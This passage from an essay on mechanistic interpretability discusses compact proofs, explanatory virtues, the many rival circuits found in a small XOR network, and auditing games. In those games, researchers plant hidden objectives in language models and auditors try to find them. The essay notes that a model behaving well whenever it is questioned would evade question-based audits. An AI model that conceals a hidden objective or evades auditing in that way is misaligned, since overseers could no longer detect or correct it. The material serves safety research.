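| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Use worst-case estimates for groups | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| The same, with cruder estimates | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |

The last column gives roughly how many separate values someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour after accepting the proof's assumptions about its structure. For brute force, this is all 64 output scores for each of the 16.8 million inputs.

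The last two rows show that knowing the mechanism can also improve a guarantee without lengthening the proof. A crude estimate adds the worst case for one part of the network to the worst case for another, even if the two can't happen on the same input. Someone who knows which part varies with which number can leave out many of these impossible combinations.

The guarantees get weaker as the proofs get shorter because a proof must assume that whatever it leaves out does the most harm possible. Wang and colleagues were more lenient with their circuit for "Mary", replacing the parts outside it with averages. Suppose there are a hundred errors of size 1, each as likely to be positive as negative. Their total is typically about 10, but a proof must allow for 100 unless it can rule out all of them having the same sign. Gross and colleagues met this problem when they simplified each table of weights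 that controls attention. The worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the guarantee became worthless. They suspect that there is often no short reason why such errors don't build up.

This standard suits the finite reader's problem well because an explanation gets credit only if it reduces the number of cases someone has to check, as "the lamp follows switch 7" did. But each proof here shows only how often the network is right, and wouldn't explain why it answered 49 instead of 50 on one occasion. A computer also does the reading, since thirty-four million operations are easy for a laptop but far too many for a person. Gross and colleagues say their proofs led to no new kind of insight into the networks.

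Researchers have since used compact proofs to help compare rival explanations. Two teams had given inconsistent accounts of networks that learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as the ways of rearranging four objects. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) turned earlier accounts and a new one into proofs, and the new account's proofs were shorter and gave tighter guarantees. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains, with a formal proof, the MLPs in networks that do clock arithmetic (on a twelve-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2). Earlier explanations had left these MLPs as black boxes.

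All these networks are tiny, and researchers had to write a proof by hand for each model and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how one could in principle build a proof from a *crosscoder*, a set of features trained to describe several layers at once. The proof's guarantee would be less accurate wherever several features act on the same neuron, which is common in language models.

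### A list of virtues

People want more from a scientific theory than a saving of work. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, compiled a list of *explanatory virtues* from four traditions in the philosophy of science:

| Tradition | What a good explanation does |
|---|---|
| Bayesian (judging theories by probability) | Fits background knowledge, makes the observed data probable, rules out many other possibilities, and ties separate observations together |
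| Thomas Kuhn | Is accurate, consistent, simple and wide in scope, and successfully predicts new data |
| David Deutsch | Makes claims that could turn out false, and is hard to vary |
| Hempel | Appeals to general laws |

They define most of these virtues mathematically. For example, *co-explanation* measures how well an explanation E ties observations x₁ to xₙ together:

log [P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E))].

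Suppose two lamps are dark and, according to E, share a fuse that had an even chance of blowing. Each lamp then had a 1/2 probability of being dark, and so did both together, which gives log₂(0.5/0.25) = 1 bit. If each lamp had its own fuse under E, the probability of both being dark would be 1/4, and the result would be 0 bits.

An explanation is *hard to vary* if no small change to it would improve its trade-off between length and error, measured by log P(data | E) − k(E), where k(E) is the explanation's complexity. With both terms in bits, this quantity is the negative of the total length that the minimum description length principle minimises.

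The measure of simplicity also matters. *Sparse autoencoders*, which break activations down into features, are usually trained to have few features active at once, and this favours a huge set of very specialised features. Description length also counts the bits needed to specify which feature is active, about 10 for one feature out of 1,000 and 25 for one out of 30 million. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, switching to this measure avoided unwanted splitting of features.

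Ayonrinde and Jaburi also rated several methods by how well each takes account of the virtues. Circuit analysis does well on causal detail and accuracy, moderately on simplicity, and badly on unification and general laws, because researchers mostly study each circuit separately. They consider compact proofs promising because the method directly rewards accuracy and simplicity. However, nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees for much larger networks.

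Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the record of every calculation that a network performs on an input its *straightforward explanation*. They accept it as a valid mechanistic explanation and don't fault its accuracy or precision, but they don't think it is a good explanation because it is highly complex, treats each input separately and predicts nothing new. It is also easy to vary, since a slight change to one weight typically makes little difference.

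They define the virtues as signs that an explanation is true. But nobody doubts that the record of calculations is true, so its problem can't be that it is false. Simplicity may be evidence of truth when researchers compare two hypotheses about what a group of neurons does. But when they judge the record, simplicity seems to matter because it helps the reader.

In a companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out that a compressed computer file is shorter than the original but usually no easier to understand. In their view, the best explanation depends on the concepts its readers already have and on what they want to do. Someone who wants to steer a model's behaviour may need only a rough explanation, while someone who has to guarantee its safety needs a precise one. They quote Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that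 people can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, and add that people also have to choose how to measure precision.

They don't conclude that every explanation is acceptable. They hold that a trained network contains a single idealised explanation of its own behaviour, and that a faithful explanation must match its intermediate steps as well as its outputs. Their view resembles Salmon's proposal that context should only select from an objective text. Their view also assumes there is one set of intermediate steps to match.

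### Eighty-five circuits in one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether only one explanation can meet the usual standards. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute *exclusive or* (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs A and B is 1. Simpler logic gates can compute XOR in several ways. One is to compute "A or B" and "A and B", then check that the first is true and the second false. Another is to compute "A but not B" and "B but not A", then check whether either is true.

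Méloux and colleagues exhaustively searched a small network and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly by themselves, with an average of 535.8 ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates. That makes about 45,500 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another.

One neuron can have several interpretations, depending on the threshold above which we count it as "on". Suppose its activation is 0.1 when inputs A and B are both 0, 0.4 when only B is 1, 0.6 when only A is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. With a threshold of 0.2, the neuron computes "A or B". With a threshold of 0.5 it copies A, and with a threshold of 0.8 it computes "A and B". Six neurons with three possible labels each would have 3⁶ = 729 combinations of labels, if every combination were consistent.

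Méloux and colleagues also tried starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network, using *interchange interventions*. For example, to test whether certain neurons carry the value of "A or B", a researcher runs the network with both inputs at 0 but replaces those neurons' activations with the ones they have when only A is 1. In the algorithm, "A or B" is now true and "A and B" is still false, so the network's output should change from 0 to 1. They tested two algorithms this way and found 159 different places where one or the other passed every test, with each algorithm passing in at least one place.

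As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one.

### When the translation does the work

Researchers who look for an algorithm in a network need an *alignment map*, which translates activations into the algorithm's variables and back. Most use linear maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task can be aligned with any network that solves it. The proof's main further assumptions are that every layer preserves all the information about the input and can still lead to any output.

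A powerful enough map can recover the input from the activations and calculate the algorithm's variable itself. After an interchange, it can write back whatever activations produce the right output. Getting the right output with such a map therefore doesn't show that the model uses the algorithm.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. The task was the one with Mary and John, and the algorithm had a single intermediate variable, which recorded the order of the names. Complex maps aligned this algorithm perfectly with models whose weights were still random and which couldn't do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only with the fully trained model, so whether the test is meaningful depends heavily on restricting it to linear maps.

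Restricting explanations to linear maps seems a sensible default for language models. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that no pretrained large language model is known to represent a causal variable non-linearly. But some small networks trained to repeat sequences do use clearly non-linear representations, so researchers who use only linear maps could miss something. The restriction also doesn't rule out any of the 45,500 explanations of XOR, because those came from merely sorting each neuron's activations into zeros and ones.

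### Whether a narrower question has one answer

Méloux and colleagues fixed both the question, how the network computes XOR, and the method of simplification, yet many explanations remained. So fixing the question doesn't guarantee a single explanation, though it can reduce the number, depending on why there are so many.

Some of the circuits may not conflict. The ten sufficient reasons for the committee's unanimous vote don't contradict each other, because each is only a set of three votes that would have been enough. Similarly, if two circuits can each compute XOR alone, both correctly answer the question of which parts would be enough. They conflict only if we claim that each is the way the network computes XOR. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists it as a common mistake to show that a circuit exists and then describe it as *the* circuit.

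The labels "A or B", "copy A" and "A and B" seem to conflict partly because they require each neuron to be either on or off. "Its activation rises with both inputs, and more with A" describes the neuron in the example without favouring any of the three labels. If someone asks which differences in its activation matter to the output, a researcher could set the activation to values between 0.1 and 0.9 and see where the output changes. This narrower question could have a single answer even though the original one didn't.

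Asking about more behaviour also helps narrow down the explanations. Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, and found fewer explanations for each gate as they added gates, up to about four. They think this may be because the network has less spare capacity for each gate.

Similar problems occur in language models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes circuits in the same model that share almost no parts but can each perform the same task faithfully. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), varying the inputs led to circuits that differed in structure but were interchangeable in function, in models with up to 1.4 billion weights. A reader could use any of these circuits to learn what the model does with a sentence, but an engineer who wants to delete the responsible parts could not use just any of them.

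Asking how a model does a task is sometimes too broad a question, and the explanation may blend answers to several narrower ones. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) mixed examples of two tasks that a model handles by different mechanisms. The standard methods found one circuit that combined both mechanisms and was about as faithful as separate circuits for each task. Variants of what people call a single task can also produce circuits that overlap little and work badly on each other's examples.

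An explanation also depends on what the actual case is compared with. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of certain groups of neurons in three families of language models. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. Two ways of disabling neurons, setting them to zero and giving them activations from another input, produced completely conflicting results for the same neurons. In Lipton's terms, the two methods use different foils, since the first compares the actual case with one where the neurons are silent and the second with one where they respond to a different text.

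Even a precisely stated question may have more than one answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) questions whether a network has one true decomposition, and recommends combining several models for different explanatory aims. Méloux and colleagues also consider whether people need a unique explanation. Physicists have no difficulty using two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different things but make identical predictions.

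That comparison works only if the rival explanations of a network agree wherever the reader will use them. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), explanations that fit the observed data equally well can diverge arbitrarily on new data. XOR has only four possible inputs, so a reader can check whether two explanations of it agree on all of them, but someone who explains a language model from 1,000 sentences can't check every sentence that people will type into it.

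### Finding a hidden objective

If several explanations pass the same tests, one could prefer the one that helps people do something they couldn't do before. *Auditing games* measure this. Researchers train a model to have a secret objective or habit, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. Marks and colleagues ran such a game with teams of auditors in 2025. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes the usual way to score a tool in these games, by comparing how well auditors do with and without it.

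Tools for inspecting a model's internals can do very well under favourable conditions. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), researchers gave two language models three odd objectives: promoting a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse, defending Ptolemy's astronomy, and slipping in praise of the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They then trained new features on what was unusual about each altered model and ranked them by how much more active they were on suspicious texts than on ordinary ones. The feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs. But the suspicious texts already contained the dessert adverts, so the researchers had the right contrast from the start. An auditor who doesn't know which prompts to try has to find that contrast first.

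*AuditBench* (2026) is a broader test, with 56 models and 14 hidden behaviours. The auditors were AI agents, which are language models that plan and carry out a series of steps by themselves. The best tools overall helped the agent question the target model in an organised way, without looking inside it. Tools that examined the target's internal activity helped with some of the models.

This is a reason not to equate more information with more help. It doesn't show that internal explanations are worthless for auditing, because these behaviours left traces in what the models said. Tools that only ask questions would have more trouble with a model that behaved well whenever it was questioned.

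In 2025 Neel Nanda and other researchers at Google DeepMind argued for judging interpretability research by practical goals. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* summarises their proposal as choosing *proxy tasks*, on which success would bring researchers closer to an ultimate goal, and measuring progress by results on those tasks. Scores for internal qualities, such as how few features are active, are weak evidence of whether a method has found the structure that the model learned.

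An advantage of this approach is that a team can fail, because it either finds the hidden objective or doesn't. Researchers who look at a circuit diagram, by contrast, can easily persuade themselves that they understand it. The approach also fits the decision-based model of Harding and colleagues, in which a good answer improves the listener's choices.

The main objection is that an explanation can be useful without being faithful to how the model works. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute about interventions that change a model's output in the expected way but may do so through pathways that are normally dormant. Similarly, someone can reliably start a car by connecting two wires under the dashboard without learning how the ignition key starts it. Defenders of the method replied that its explanations still let people predict and control the model. That reply is enough for readers who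 want only prediction and control under the same conditions.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* points out that success on a proxy task supports a stronger claim only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. In auditing games, for example, researchers usually plant the hidden behaviour with a short, narrow course of extra training, which may leave traces of its own. A tool that detected those traces would score well but could miss an objective that arose during ordinary training. *Would this change your answer?* acknowledges that results can depend heavily on how researchers trained the model, and that it is unclear whether they carry over to behaviour nobody planted.

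How much faithfulness matters depends partly on how the reader will use the explanation. A reader who will use it once, on a case like those already tried, has little reason to care whether its intermediate steps are right. The less the reader knows about where the explanation will be used, the more those steps matter.

### Readers that are AI systems

An AI agent can read faster than any person and doesn't get bored, so it might seem able to use a complete account without anyone shortening it. Researchers now give such agents interpretability tools. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) presents InterpAgent, which proposes an explanation of a feature, tests it, and revises it based on the results. This removes much of the work that made explanations slow and expensive for people to produce.

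So far, agents also need explanations to be shortened. In *AuditBench*, the raw output of tools that looked inside a model was too long and noisy for agents to use, so the researchers had to add several stages of filtering. Even then, agents sometimes failed to make good use of relevant evidence that a tool had found. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, reports that interpretability agents got no clear benefit from *activation oracles*, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

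These results are for particular agents and tools, and better agents will probably handle more. Some limits will remain, however fast they read. A computer that tested 1,000 sets a second would get through the 67 million sets of heads in the circuit for "Mary" in under 19 hours. But a circuit of 200 neurons has about 10⁶⁰ sets, too many for any computer to test. An agent would have to guess which sets mattered, as a person would, but it could test far more guesses.

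An AI reader may also need a different explanation from a person. If the best explanation depends on the reader's concepts, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue, an AI might do best with one that uses thousands of features with no English names. It would then have to write a report translating its findings for the people who decide whether to release the model, and it would make most of the cuts in detail there.

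Leaving out detail only at the reporting stage creates a problem of trust. Suppose an agent examines 10,000 features and reports that none of them serves a hidden objective. As with the switch table, a person who rechecks 300 labels at random will probably find a mistake if at least 1 per cent of the 10,000 are wrong. But if the only wrong label is on the one feature that matters, the chance of finding it is only 3 per cent. InterpAgent helps by keeping a record of its tests, so people can see how it reached each conclusion, but they still have to choose which of the many records to read.

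A formal proof would make an explanation easier to check, because a computer can verify the proof and the reader doesn't have to trust whoever wrote it. The reader would have to understand only the statement it proves, such as "this network picks the largest number at least 95 per cent of the time". To prove anything about a hidden objective, somebody would first have to define mathematically what counts as having one.
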